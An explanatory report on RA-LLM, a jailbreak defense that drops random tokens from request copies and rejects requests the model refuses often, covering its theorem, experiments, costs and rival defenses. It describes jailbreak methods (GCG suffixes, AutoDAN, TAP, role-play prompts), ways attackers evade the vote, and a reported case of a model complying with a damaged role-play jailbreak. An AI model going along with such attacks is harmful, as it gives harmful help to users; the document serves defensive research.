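# RA-LLM: a jailbreak defense that drops random words from a request and counts refusals

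## The problem and how RA-LLM checks a request

RA-LLM (Robustly Aligned LLM) is a defense that makes it harder to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. It leaves the large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot unchanged. When a request arrives, RA-LLM makes several copies, removes a share of the words at random from each, and sends the copies to the model. If the model refuses enough of them, RA-LLM rejects the request. Otherwise the user gets the model's answer to the full request.

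Bochuan Cao, Yuanpu Cao, Lu Lin and Jinghui Chen at Pennsylvania State University proposed RA-LLM in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. They posted the first version on 18 September 2023 and a third in June 2024. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, held in Bangkok in August 2024.

### Aligned models and jailbreaks

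Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests. Gray Swan's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a retrospective by researchers who built one of the attacks below, describes how developers used fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to make chatbots refuse to explain things like how to build a bomb or hotwire a car. The RA-LLM paper calls a model with this training "aligned", meaning that it refuses most harmful requests when they are made plainly. Elsewhere in AI safety, the word has a wider meaning, which concerns whether a system's goals match those of the people it serves.

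A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The paper calls this an "alignment-breaking attack". Jailbreaks remain a problem. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested flagship models from four companies in July 2026. For some models they found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests, and for others they found none.

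Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM against jailbreaks from four sources:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a program that starts from a meaningless string and swaps its tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a model reads text, until the string makes the model comply.
- AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote and evolves readable variants of it with a genetic algorithm, keeping the ones that work best.
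- TAP (Tree of Attacks) has a second language model, often a stronger one, rewrite and refine a prompt.
- Handwritten prompts usually set up an elaborate role-play or tell the model to open its reply with words of agreement, and anyone can paste them in without any computing.

The first kind produces gibberish and the others produce prose, a difference that matters for how well the defense ought to work.

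### The threat model

The paper describes all of these attacks with one formula. The attacker has a harmful question $x$ and adds to it an adversarial prompt $p_{adv}$, the text whose job is to make the model answer. The model receives

$$x_{adv} = x \oplus p_{adv},$$

where $\oplus$ stands for insertion. The adversarial prompt may go before the question, after it or in the middle of it. The attacker succeeds if the model gives an affirmative answer to $x$.

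This picture rests on two assumptions. The first, which is explicit, is that the model refuses in most cases when it receives $x$ alone. RA-LLM needs this because it detects harmful content only through the model's refusals, so a harmful question that the model answers when it is asked plainly will also pass through RA-LLM. The second, which is built into the formula, is that $x$ appears in the request as readable text. This fails when an attacker translates the question into a cipher or spreads it over several innocent-looking messages, because the request then contains no plain $x$ for the model to refuse.

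### Why dropping words should help

RA-LLM relies on the idea that an adversarial prompt is more fragile than the harmful question it accompanies. A question usually keeps its meaning when a few words are missing, but a GCG suffix may stop working because the search that produced it chose each token to work with all the others in place. *SmoothLLM*, a related defense, exploits the same weakness by changing individual characters.

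Such a suffix would rarely reach the model undamaged. If a request has 40 tokens, half of them question and half suffix, dropping 30% at random removes 12 tokens from each copy. The suffix survives whole only if all 12 come from the question, which has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of happening. Almost every copy therefore contains a broken suffix and a question missing about six of its 20 tokens.

A suffix can still work with some of its words missing. In the paper's example, a request for bomb-making instructions is followed by a nonsense suffix. The model refuses two of three shortened copies and starts to answer the third. A single shortened copy would be an unreliable test, so RA-LLM takes a vote over many. In a second example, someone asks how hard it is to get a PhD in computer science, and the model answers all three shortened copies, although one is missing the word "computer".

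The argument that dropping words disables an adversarial prompt is weaker when the prompt is prose. The question survives the loss of some words because ordinary language is redundant, and so is a role-play scenario written in ordinary language. Most readers could follow one with three words in ten missing, and a language model may be able to as well. In an example in the paper's appendix, the model complied with a role-play prompt that had many of its words removed, and began listing steps for an attack on software. How well RA-LLM stops fluent jailbreaks therefore has to be measured, and in the paper's own tests about one handwritten jailbreak in ten got through.

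### The alignment check

The building block is a function that Cao and colleagues call the alignment check, or AC. It takes the model's reply and looks for a stock refusal. If $f(x)$ is the reply of model $f$ to request $x$, then

$$AC(f(x)) = \begin{cases} \text{Fail}, & \text{if } f(x) \text{ contains a typical refusal phrase} \\ \text{Pass}, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

"Fail" here means that the request failed the check because the model refused it. In practice, AC is a text search. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can not", so AC returns Fail if the reply starts with any phrase from a list of these openings.

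Matching phrases takes little compute, but it is crude because it doesn't assess whether the content is harmful. If a user mentions a bereavement and the chatbot replies "I'm sorry to hear that", the check would count the reply as a refusal. It may also miss a reply that avoids a harmful question without apologizing. In another example in the appendix, the model answers a role-play prompt that has had words dropped with vague remarks about being a language model, and whether that counts as a refusal depends on which phrases are in the list. Anyone using RA-LLM with a new model or in another language would have to check that the list still matches how the model refuses.

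AC adds no protection on its own. A system that rejected a request when AC returned Fail, and otherwise passed on the model's reply, would behave just like the bare model, as the authors point out. A successful jailbreak produces a reply without a refusal, so AC passes it. The setup is still useful because a separate part now makes the decision, and that part can be replaced with a stricter one.

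### The robust alignment check

The stricter part is the robust alignment check, or RAC. It demands that the request pass AC as written and also that it keep passing, most of the time, when random tokens go missing:

$$RAC(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Fail}, & \text{if } AC(f(x)) = \text{Fail} \\ \text{Fail}, & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_{r \sim U(p)}\big(AC(f([x]_r)) = \text{Fail}\big) > t \\ \text{Pass}, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

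$r$ is a mask, a list of the token positions to keep, and $[x]_r$ is the request cut down to those positions. $U(p)$ means that every mask that drops a share $p$ of the tokens is equally likely. By the middle line, the request fails the check if the probability that the model refuses a randomly shortened copy is above the threshold $t$.

Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a request of realistic length. A request of 40 tokens has about 5.6 billion possible masks at $p = 0.3$, and each would need its own reply from the model. RA-LLM estimates the probability from a random sample instead, a technique known as Monte Carlo sampling. The paper's Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

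1. RA-LLM sends the full request to the model and applies AC to the reply. If AC returns Fail, RA-LLM rejects the request and stops.
2. It draws a random mask that keeps a share $(1-p)$ of the tokens. The draw is without replacement, so every copy of a given request has the same length.
3. It sends the shortened copy to the model, cuts the reply off after about 10 tokens, and applies AC. Ten tokens are enough because refusals show themselves in the opening words. A Fail counts as 1 and a Pass as 0.
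4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried $n$ copies, then divides the number of refusals by $n$. If the result is greater than $t$, it rejects the request.
5. If the request has survived to this point, RA-LLM returns the model's reply from step 1.

By default, RA-LLM makes 20 copies of the request ($n = 20$), drops a random 30% of the tokens from each ($p = 0.3$), and rejects the request if the model refuses more than a fifth of the copies ($t = 0.2$).

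Because the user gets the reply to the full request, dropping words can affect whether the user gets an answer but never the quality of that answer. Because of step 1, RA-LLM can add refusals but never remove one the model already makes, so the only error it can introduce on harmless requests is to refuse one the model would have answered.

### Why the threshold is not zero

Random dropping can make a model appear to refuse a harmless request. In the paper's example, "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?" after losing a token. The model may reply that it cannot answer such an unclear question, in words close to those it uses for harmful requests, and AC cannot distinguish confusion from refusal. If harmless requests never drew refusals, the natural setting would be $t = 0$, which rejects a request when a single copy is refused. With random dropping, that setting would reject a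 harmless question because of one confused reply.

Suppose the model refuses 5% of the shortened copies of a harmless request. The chance that it refuses at least one of 20 copies is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, so a defense that rejected a request after a single refusal would reject this one more often than it answered it. At $t = 0.2$, the chance of rejection falls to about 0.3%.

The authors also suggest that a developer could train the model to start every refusal of a harmful request with a special token. AC would then need only the first token of each reply, and it would no longer count confused replies as refusals. The authors left this to future work. RA-LLM would lose its main convenience, since it currently needs no further training of the model.

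### The vote in numbers

The same arithmetic covers the whole vote. Let $q$ be the probability that the model refuses a randomly shortened copy of a given request. RA-LLM draws the masks independently, so if the model always gives the same reply to the same text, the number of refusals among 20 copies follows a binomial distribution. Algorithm 1 rejects when the share of refusals is greater than 0.2. Four refusals out of 20 make exactly 0.2, which is not greater, so rejection takes five or more:

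$$P(\text{reject}) = \sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k} q^k (1-q)^{20-k}.$$

An appendix to the paper gives a slightly different rule. It describes a shortcut that ends the vote once the outcome is settled. With this shortcut, RA-LLM marks a request as malicious as soon as it counts $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ refusals. The table gives the chance of rejection under both rules for requests that the model did not refuse in step 1.

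| Chance that the model refuses one copy ($q$) | Rejected at 5 or more refusals (Algorithm 1) | Rejected at 4 or more (appendix) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The rules differ most near the threshold. For requests whose shortened copies the model refuses half the time, the choice of rule hardly matters. For harmless requests at $q = 0.05$, the appendix rule wrongly rejects about six times as many as the other rule, but still fewer than 2%.

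The table also shows that RA-LLM catches a jailbreak almost every time, even when the model goes along with half of the shortened copies. Because the threshold is low, the method can tolerate a suffix that sometimes still works after words are dropped.

For requests between the clear cases, the outcome depends partly on chance. The exact RAC would reject every request with $q = 0.3$, since 0.3 is above the threshold, but Algorithm 1 with 20 sampled copies lets about 24% of them through. A larger $n$ would narrow the range of $q$ where this happens but require more calls to the model. Repeated attempts also help an attacker, because Algorithm 1 draws new masks each time. At $q = 0.3$, an attacker who sends the same text three times has about a 56% chance of getting it through at least once.

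## What the theorem guarantees

RA-LLM rejects a request when the model's refusal rate on the shortened copies exceeds a threshold, so an attacker tries to keep that rate low. Theorem 3.1 in the RA-LLM paper limits how far the attacker can lower it. If two conditions hold, the rate stays above the threshold whatever the adversarial prompt contains. At the default settings, however, the conditions can hold only if the adversarial prompt is one token long.

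### The statement

The theorem covers an attacker who inserts an adversarial prompt of $M$ tokens, as one block at any position $j$, into a harmful question $x$ of $N$ tokens. It compares the resulting request with a padded text, $x_{pad}^{j}$, which has $M$ filler tokens in place of the attacker's block. The two texts have the same length, so the same masks apply to both. The padded text is used only in the proof, and RA-LLM never builds it.

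Each shortened copy keeps $K = (N+M)(1-p)$ tokens. The chance that at least one adversarial token is among them is

$$c = 1 - \frac{\binom{N}{K}}{\binom{N+M}{K}}.$$

The fraction is the number of masks that keep only question tokens, divided by the number of all masks. The theorem then says that if

$$N \ge \frac{M(1-p)}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad \min_j \, \mathbb{P}_{r \sim U(p)}\big(AC(f([x_{pad}^{j}]_r)) = \text{Fail}\big) > t + c,$$

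RA-LLM rejects the attacked request, provided the number of trials $n$ is "sufficiently large".

The condition on length is equivalent to $p(N+M) \ge M$, which means each copy must lose at least $M$ tokens. Otherwise, no copy could lose the whole adversarial prompt. At $p = 0.3$, the question must be at least two and a third times as long as the adversarial prompt. A 20-token question with a 20-token suffix fails this condition because each copy loses only 12 tokens.

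The other condition is that the model must refuse shortened copies of the padded question with a probability above $t + c$, wherever the padding sits. Neither condition depends on the wording of the adversarial prompt, so the guarantee would cover gibberish, fluent prose and attacks not yet invented.

### The proof

The proof divides the masks into two groups. With probability $1 - c$, a mask removes every adversarial token. The attacked request and the padded text then shrink to exactly the same words, and the model is equally likely to refuse either. With probability $c$, some adversarial token survives. Here the proof assumes the worst: the model refuses all such copies of the padded text and none of the attacked request. The two refusal rates can therefore differ by at most $c$, which gives

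$$\mathbb{P}(\text{attacked copy refused}) \ge \mathbb{P}(\text{padded copy refused}) - c > t.$$

The argument is short and correct, but very pessimistic, because it assumes that one surviving token of a 20-token suffix is as dangerous as the whole suffix.

### The numbers at the default settings

Cao and colleagues do not put numbers into the theorem. The figures below were calculated for this report by entering the paper's default settings, $p = 0.3$ and $t = 0.2$, into the formula.

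If a question has nine tokens and the adversarial prompt has one, each copy keeps seven of the ten tokens, and 36 of the 120 possible masks drop the adversarial token. This gives $c = 0.7$, so the model must refuse the padded question more than 90% of the time for the guarantee to apply. A model might refuse a plainly harmful question that often.

With eight question tokens and two adversarial ones, only eight of the 120 masks remove both adversarial tokens, so $c$ is about 0.93 and $t + c$ is about 1.13. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no model, however strict, can meet the condition.

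The same limit applies to questions of any length. The condition can hold only if $1 - c$, the chance of losing every adversarial token, is greater than $t$. That chance is at most $p^M$ (leaving aside rounding when $p(N+M)$ is not a whole number), because each adversarial token that goes uses up one of the removals. The theorem therefore needs

$$p^M > t.$$

Only a one-token suffix passes, since its $p^M$ is 0.3, which is more than 0.2. For two tokens, $p^M$ falls to 0.09, and for 20 tokens it is about 1 in 29 billion.

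A tighter proof would require a lower refusal rate from the model, but it still would not cover two adversarial tokens. If the model refuses more than $t/(1-c)$ of the copies with no adversarial tokens, those refusals are enough by themselves. In the one-token example, this lowers the requirement from 90% to 67%. With two adversarial tokens, refusing every copy that contains neither would give a refusal rate of at most 9%, which is below $t$.

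The words "sufficiently large" also matter. In the one-token case, the best the theorem can promise is a refusal rate of 0.3, for a model that refuses every padded copy. At that rate, as the earlier calculation showed, a vote over 20 copies lets about 24% of attempts through. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a bound that shows how many copies a vote needs. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the share of refusals among $n$ copies falls below the true rate by no more than

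$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}.$$

This formula requires about 150 copies to distinguish 0.3 from 0.2 with 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, so fewer would be enough, but 20 are too few.

### What other settings would buy

A developer could extend the guarantee by dropping more tokens or lowering the threshold. The table gives the value that the dropping ratio $p$ must exceed before the theorem can cover an adversarial prompt of a given length.

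| Adversarial tokens ($M$) | $p$ must exceed, at $t = 0.2$ | $p$ must exceed, at $t = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

These are minimums for long questions, and short ones need more. For a 20-token question with a 20-token suffix at $t = 0.2$, $p$ has to reach 0.95, which leaves two tokens per copy. The model would then have to refuse more than 95% of the copies of the padded question. About 24% of those copies contain nothing but padding, so only a model that refused almost everything could meet this requirement.

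Lowering the threshold is no better, because it makes the defense reject more harmless requests. At $p = 0.3$, extending the guarantee to a second adversarial token requires $t$ below 0.09, so two refusals out of 20 are enough to reject a request. If the model refuses 5% of the shortened copies of a harmless request, this rule rejects the request about 26% of the time, compared with 0.3% at the default threshold. Extending the guarantee to a third token requires $t$ below 0.027, so a single refusal is enough.

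Cao and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to $t = 0.35$ for developers who care most about answering harmless requests. Since 0.3 is less than 0.35, the theorem then covers no adversarial prompts, but RA-LLM still stopped most GCG attacks in their test at this setting.

The theorem is valid, but it does not explain why RA-LLM works in experiments. The suffixes in those experiments are far longer than one token, so the defense depends on damaged suffixes usually failing, which the proof does not consider. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to text-ranking models, explicitly states this premise, that keeping only some of an attacker's words usually does not fool the model. The premise is an observation about known attacks, and an attacker can try to write a prompt for which it is false.

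### Randomized smoothing

The proof adapts randomized smoothing, a technique Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If an attacker changes the image only slightly, its noisy copies are distributed much like those of the original, so a large enough majority cannot change. This gives a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a certain size, called the certified radius, alters the answer.

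RanMASK, a 2023 method by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, uses masking in place of slight Gaussian noise, which has no equivalent for words. It hides random words in many copies of a text and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. If the attacker has changed few words and the masks hide most of the text, many copies contain none of the changes. Cao and colleagues say this work inspired part of their proof.

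Certificates based on masking or deleting words are small even when they work well. *CERT-ED* (2024) compares RanMASK, which hides far more of the text than RA-LLM does, with a method that deletes words, using film reviews averaging 231 words. An ordinary classifier judged 93.5% of the reviews correctly. With 80% of the words masked, RanMASK scored 90.2% and had a median certified radius of one word. Masking 90% raised the radius to two words and lowered accuracy to 86.9%, and at 95% RanMASK did no better than guessing. With 95% of the words deleted, the other method still scored 85.6% and had a radius of three words.

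The problem is worse for a chatbot because a harmful question may depend on two or three words, while a review contains many words that point to the same verdict. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) also fine-tuned its certified text classifiers on masked text so that they learned to handle the gaps. RA-LLM uses a chatbot without this fine-tuning, which is a practical reason to drop only 30% of the words.

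Wang and Jia place RA-LLM and RanMASK in the same family, the "random subspace method". This older technique, first used with decision trees, makes predictions from random subsets of an input's features and combines them by a vote. In RA-LLM, the features are tokens, and a threshold replaces the majority vote. In their own main tests of RA-LLM, Wang and Jia dropped 40% of the words and set the threshold at 0.1. By the rule above, those settings could cover two adversarial words, since $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is above the threshold and $0.4^3 = 0.064$ is below it.

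### Certificates that assume a fragile attack

*SmoothLLM*'s guarantee covers much longer suffixes because it assumes, as RA-LLM's theorem does not, that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. In the attacks on Llama 2, the average request is 168 characters long, with a 95-character suffix. If 10% of the characters in each copy are changed and $k$ is 5, about 99% of the copies have enough changes in the suffix to disable it, and a majority vote over ten copies almost never fails.

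The assumption is too strong, as Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found when they measured how attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models weaken as more characters change. Success declined along an exponential curve and did not drop to zero at any particular $k$. They propose a weaker condition, "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable", under which an attack with at least $k$ changed characters still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with randomly swapped characters, their fitted curve was

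$$ASR(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which falls below 5% at six changed characters. From this they calculate that ten copies typically give a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

This certificate is more realistic, but it depends on a measurement of existing attacks. The curve averages over many suffixes, while the condition has to hold for the one an attacker sends. An average of 5% could include a few suffixes that survive nearly every change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, and they warn that the curve may not apply to other models.

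Lin and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. Their bound gives a sufficient number of copies once the refusal rate for a single copy is high. To get that rate, they assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the share of the text disturbed. The proof does not rule out an attacker finding a prompt that breaks this assumption.

Fluent jailbreaks may do so already. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that SmoothLLM's certificate does not cover these prompts, which have no compact suffix to damage. They tried 100 such prompts on six open-weight models. Four of the models refused every prompt without any defense. Adding SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38% on one of the other two and lowered it from 56% to 49% on the other.

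### Certificates that assume nothing about the attack

Without an assumption of fragility, the guarantees shrink to a few tokens again. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derived certificates for several kinds of random masking and replacement. They applied the certificates to models that detect harmful requests, because detection is easier to certify than a chatbot's replies. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the certified radius averaged 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could alter only a suffix, a detector built on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41 tokens.

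*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average radius above 14 tokens while keeping 70% of the text, but the paper's proof does not support this figure. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a copy contains none of the altered tokens. The theorem requires the winning answer to lead by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but the proof gives $2 - 2\rho$. With 70% of the tokens kept, $\rho$ is 0.3 for one altered token. The required lead is then 1.4, and a lead cannot exceed 1, so the proof does not certify the defense against even one altered token.

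Better mathematics probably could not extend such a guarantee to 20 freely chosen tokens. Chen and colleagues observe that a suffix of that length can change what a request means, for instance by asking the model to explain why the act is dangerous. The model should answer that request, but a theorem that guaranteed refusal for every 20-token addition would require the model to refuse it. A useful guarantee for long prompts therefore has to define which additions count as attacks.

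## What the authors' experiments found

The theorem covers only one-token suffixes, so the evidence for RA-LLM comes from experiments. Cao and colleagues ran theirs in 2023 and 2024 on models of that time. In most experiments, RA-LLM cut the attack success rate (ASR) from roughly 80–100% to between 7% and 17%. The exception was AutoDAN on one model, where about 40% of attacks still succeeded.

### How they ran the tests

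The authors used two small open-weight chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, both built on Meta's LLaMA. For handwritten jailbreaks they added OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection released with GCG. Cao and colleagues ran GCG, kept 150 requests for which it had found a working suffix, and reused those requests to test AutoDAN and TAP. The success rates without a defense are close to 100% partly because of this selection, so they don't show how often GCG works on a new request.

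For the handwritten jailbreaks, the authors combined 30 AdvBench questions with each of the five prompts that users of a jailbreak-sharing website had voted most effective. This also makes 150 requests, but they use only five different jailbreak prompts. An average success rate of 12% could therefore mean that every prompt sometimes worked, or that one worked 60% of the time and the other four never did.

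The authors measured the benign answering rate (BAR) on 150 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real queries that people typed into Bing. Most of these are ordinary questions. The authors did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would have been a harder test.

The authors counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this text matching a crude proxy and note that most researchers now have a language model judge the reply instead. Text matching counts a rambling or useless reply as a success, so the measured attack success rates may be too high both with and without the defense.

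### Attack success rates

| Attack | Model | ASR without defense | ASR with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, suffix made for one request | Vicuna | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| | Guanaco | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| GCG, transferred suffix | Vicuna | 83.3% | 11.3% |
| | Guanaco | 78.7% | 8.7% |
| Handwritten prompts | Vicuna | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| | Guanaco | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 8.0% |
| TAP | Vicuna | 98.0% | 16.0% |
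| | Guanaco | 98.0% | 12.7% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 90.7% | 42.0% |
| | Guanaco | 98.7% | 16.7% |

A transferred suffix is one that GCG optimized across several models and requests at once, so that an attacker can reuse it.

With 150 requests per row, a rate of 10.7% means 16 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 17%, so most of the differences in the last column are too small to interpret. The fall from 98.7% is far too large to be due to chance, and so is the gap between AutoDAN on Vicuna and the other results.

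In the abstract, the authors claim attack success rates of "around 10% or less", but in an appendix they report a higher rate for AutoDAN on Vicuna. A variant of AutoDAN that uses a GPT model to reword its prompts also exceeded 10%, reaching 41.3% on Vicuna and 15.3% on Guanaco.

If each copy of a request has a 30% chance of being refused, only about 24% of requests get past RA-LLM. For 42% to get past, many of the AutoDAN prompts must have kept working in well over 70% of the copies. Their fluency could explain some of this, but probably not all of it, because the handwritten prompts are fluent too and only 12% of those got through on the same model. One possible reason is that AutoDAN keeps the variants that work best, which may also be the ones most likely to work with words missing. Cao and colleagues offer no explanation. The figure on Guanaco is much lower, so the result depends on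 the model as well as the prompt.

RA-LLM did best against an attack that has to make the model produce one exact harmful sentence. In an early test on Vicuna, this attack succeeded 84% of the time without a defense and 0% of the time with RA-LLM.

### Harmless questions

RA-LLM refused very few of the Bing questions that the models would otherwise have answered. On Vicuna, BAR fell from 99.3% to 98.7%, or one question out of 150. On Guanaco it fell from 95.3% to 92.0%, or five questions, which the authors list among the method's limitations. GPT-3.5 answered 99.3% with or without the defense. The authors attribute this to larger models' better grasp of meaning. That is plausible, since a model that can guess the missing words has less reason to reply that it doesn't understand. Guessing missing words could also help a model follow a jailbreak that has lost some of its words, though the handwritten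 prompts did no better on GPT-3.5 than on the smaller models.

### Changing the settings

The authors varied one setting at a time on Vicuna, using GCG attacks.

The authors tried dropping ratios $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4. Dropping more tokens stopped more attacks but made the model refuse noticeably more of the harmless questions.

The threshold $t$, which they varied from 0 to 0.4, involves the same trade-off, with lower values rejecting more requests of both kinds. At $t = 0.35$, RA-LLM rejected no harmless question that Vicuna would have answered, and 15.3% of the attacks succeeded. The default of 0.2 rejected one more harmless question and stopped seven more attacks, out of 150 each. Rejection takes eight refusals out of 20 at $t = 0.35$ and five at the default. Most of the GCG attacks still drew eight or more, so most of their suffixes failed at least three more times than the default requires.

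The number of copies $n$ mattered least. With 10 or 15 copies instead of 20, BAR stayed close to 100% and ASR stayed fairly low. The binomial formula predicts this. If the model refuses half the copies of an attack, a vote over 10 copies catches it 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for 20. For a harmless request whose copies the model refuses 5% of the time, the chance of rejection rises from 0.3% with 20 copies to about 1.2% with 10. Halving the number of copies roughly halves the computation the check needs, so a developer might well accept these higher error rates.

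### Comparison with LLM Self Defense

LLM Self Defense checks the reply instead of the request. A language model, which may be a second copy of the one that wrote the reply, judges whether the reply is harmful. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested this on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two models. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful replies and all of those from Llama 2, with no false alarms when the question came after the text. Llama 2 caught just as many but wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless replies and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came before the text, Llama 2's false alarms rose to 42% and 80%, and included an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. The researchers could not get GCG to work, so their test contained no GCG attacks.

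Cao and colleagues supplied that test.

| Defense against GCG | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: BAR | Guanaco: ASR | Guanaco: BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Self Defense, model judges itself | 22.7% | 68.7% | 52.0% | 41.3% |
| Self Defense, GPT-3.5 judges | 8.0% | 90.0% | 8.7% | 87.3% |
| RA-LLM | 10.7% | 98.7% | 6.7% | 92.0% |

The small models were poor judges. They often ignored the required answer format, continued the text they were supposed to assess, or gave no answer. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Self Defense stopped about as many attacks as RA-LLM but refused more harmless questions. RA-LLM's advantage here is that it needs no stronger model, which matters less as the protected models themselves become better judges. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that pre-trained models identified attacked inputs and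 outputs with high accuracy, even where dedicated safety classifiers failed on text with adversarial suffixes. Attackers could still target the evaluating model, but self-evaluation remained the strongest defense compared in that paper.

### Comparison with perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter rejects text that looks like gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token,

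$$\log \text{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary sentences score low and GCG suffixes score very high.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the filter's cutoff at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that the suffix would trigger it rather than the question. On five models, the filter caught 99% to 100% of the GCG prompts. A second version, which scores the text in windows of ten tokens, caught all of them. The two versions also wrongly flagged about 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. When the researchers changed GCG to seek low perplexity as well, the attack had difficulty meeting both goals, although it succeeded more often with shorter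 suffixes.

In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the filter let through none of the GCG attacks on Vicuna and 4% of those on Guanaco, a better result than RA-LLM's. It let through every handwritten prompt, because text written by a person has normal perplexity. The filter's figures seem to count only its own decisions, not the model's replies, since they show 100% of handwritten attacks succeeding on Guanaco when only 94.7% succeeded with no defense. Counting the replies would not change the conclusion that the filter fails to stop handwritten attacks.

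Google's tests on Gemini 1.5 showed the same pattern for attacks hidden in material that a model reads during a task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a filter may reject them by mistake.

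RA-LLM therefore adds most against readable jailbreaks. For gibberish alone, the filter is both cheaper and more effective.

### What the check costs

The authors timed RA-LLM on 150 attack requests, using one workstation graphics card. Vicuna took 21.0 seconds on average to answer without the defense, and RA-LLM added 3.9 seconds, or 18.7%. Guanaco took 30.4 seconds, and RA-LLM added 3.8 seconds, or about 12%. The perplexity filter added 6.9% on Vicuna. Self Defense added 234%, probably because the judge wrote long answers when it only needed to say yes or no. Limiting the length of those answers, as RA-LLM does with its own, would probably reduce the delay.

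RA-LLM reports little extra time because it measured early stopping on attacks. The vote on an attack ends at the fourth refusal, which may come after only five or six copies. With a harmless request, even if the model refuses nothing, RA-LLM must try 17 of the 20 copies before four refusals become impossible. When the authors forced all 20 trials, the extra time was 44.1% on Vicuna and 42.3% on Guanaco. Harmless requests should therefore add at least 85% of that, or roughly 36% to 44% extra time, and most of the requests a chatbot receives are harmless. The percentage would be higher for questions with short answers, since the check takes about the same time regardless of the answer's length. A provider could run the copies in parallel to shorten the wait, but would lose some of the savings from early stopping.

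For developers who pay by the token, the paper gives a formula. Let $l_{in}$ and $l_{out}$ be the lengths of the request and the answer, $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ the prices per token, and $t_{max}$ the ten-token limit on replies to the copies. Without early stopping, the extra cost relative to the normal cost is at most

$$\frac{n(1-p)\,l_{in}c_{in} + n\,t_{max}c_{out}}{l_{in}c_{in} + l_{out}c_{out}}.$$

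The authors calculated the added cost using their own averages of 23 tokens per request and 275 per answer. RA-LLM added 125% to the bill at GPT-4's prices at the time ($0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens) and 150% at GPT-3.5's prices.

These averages describe very short requests. The check is affordable for search-style questions but becomes very expensive when a user pastes in a long document. The cost of generating the short replies stays fixed, but the model has to process 70% of the request 20 times, equivalent to processing the whole request 14 more times. With the answer length and GPT-4 prices unchanged, the check would add about 9.3 times the base cost for a 1,000-token request and about 13.3 times for a 10,000-token request.

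### Attacks designed with the defense in mind

All the results so far come from attacks aimed at the undefended model. Cao and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, which take RA-LLM into account.

In one experiment, the attacker repeated the adversarial prompt several times so that random dropping would be less likely to damage every copy. RA-LLM let through 11% of attacks with a single copy, and 5%, 6% and 3% with two, three and five copies. This decline was mostly due to repetition weakening the attack itself, since its success rate on the undefended model also fell, from 100% to 46%, 34% and 31%. Among the repeated attacks that still worked on the undefended model, 11%, 18% and 10% also got past RA-LLM, about the same as the 11% for a single copy.

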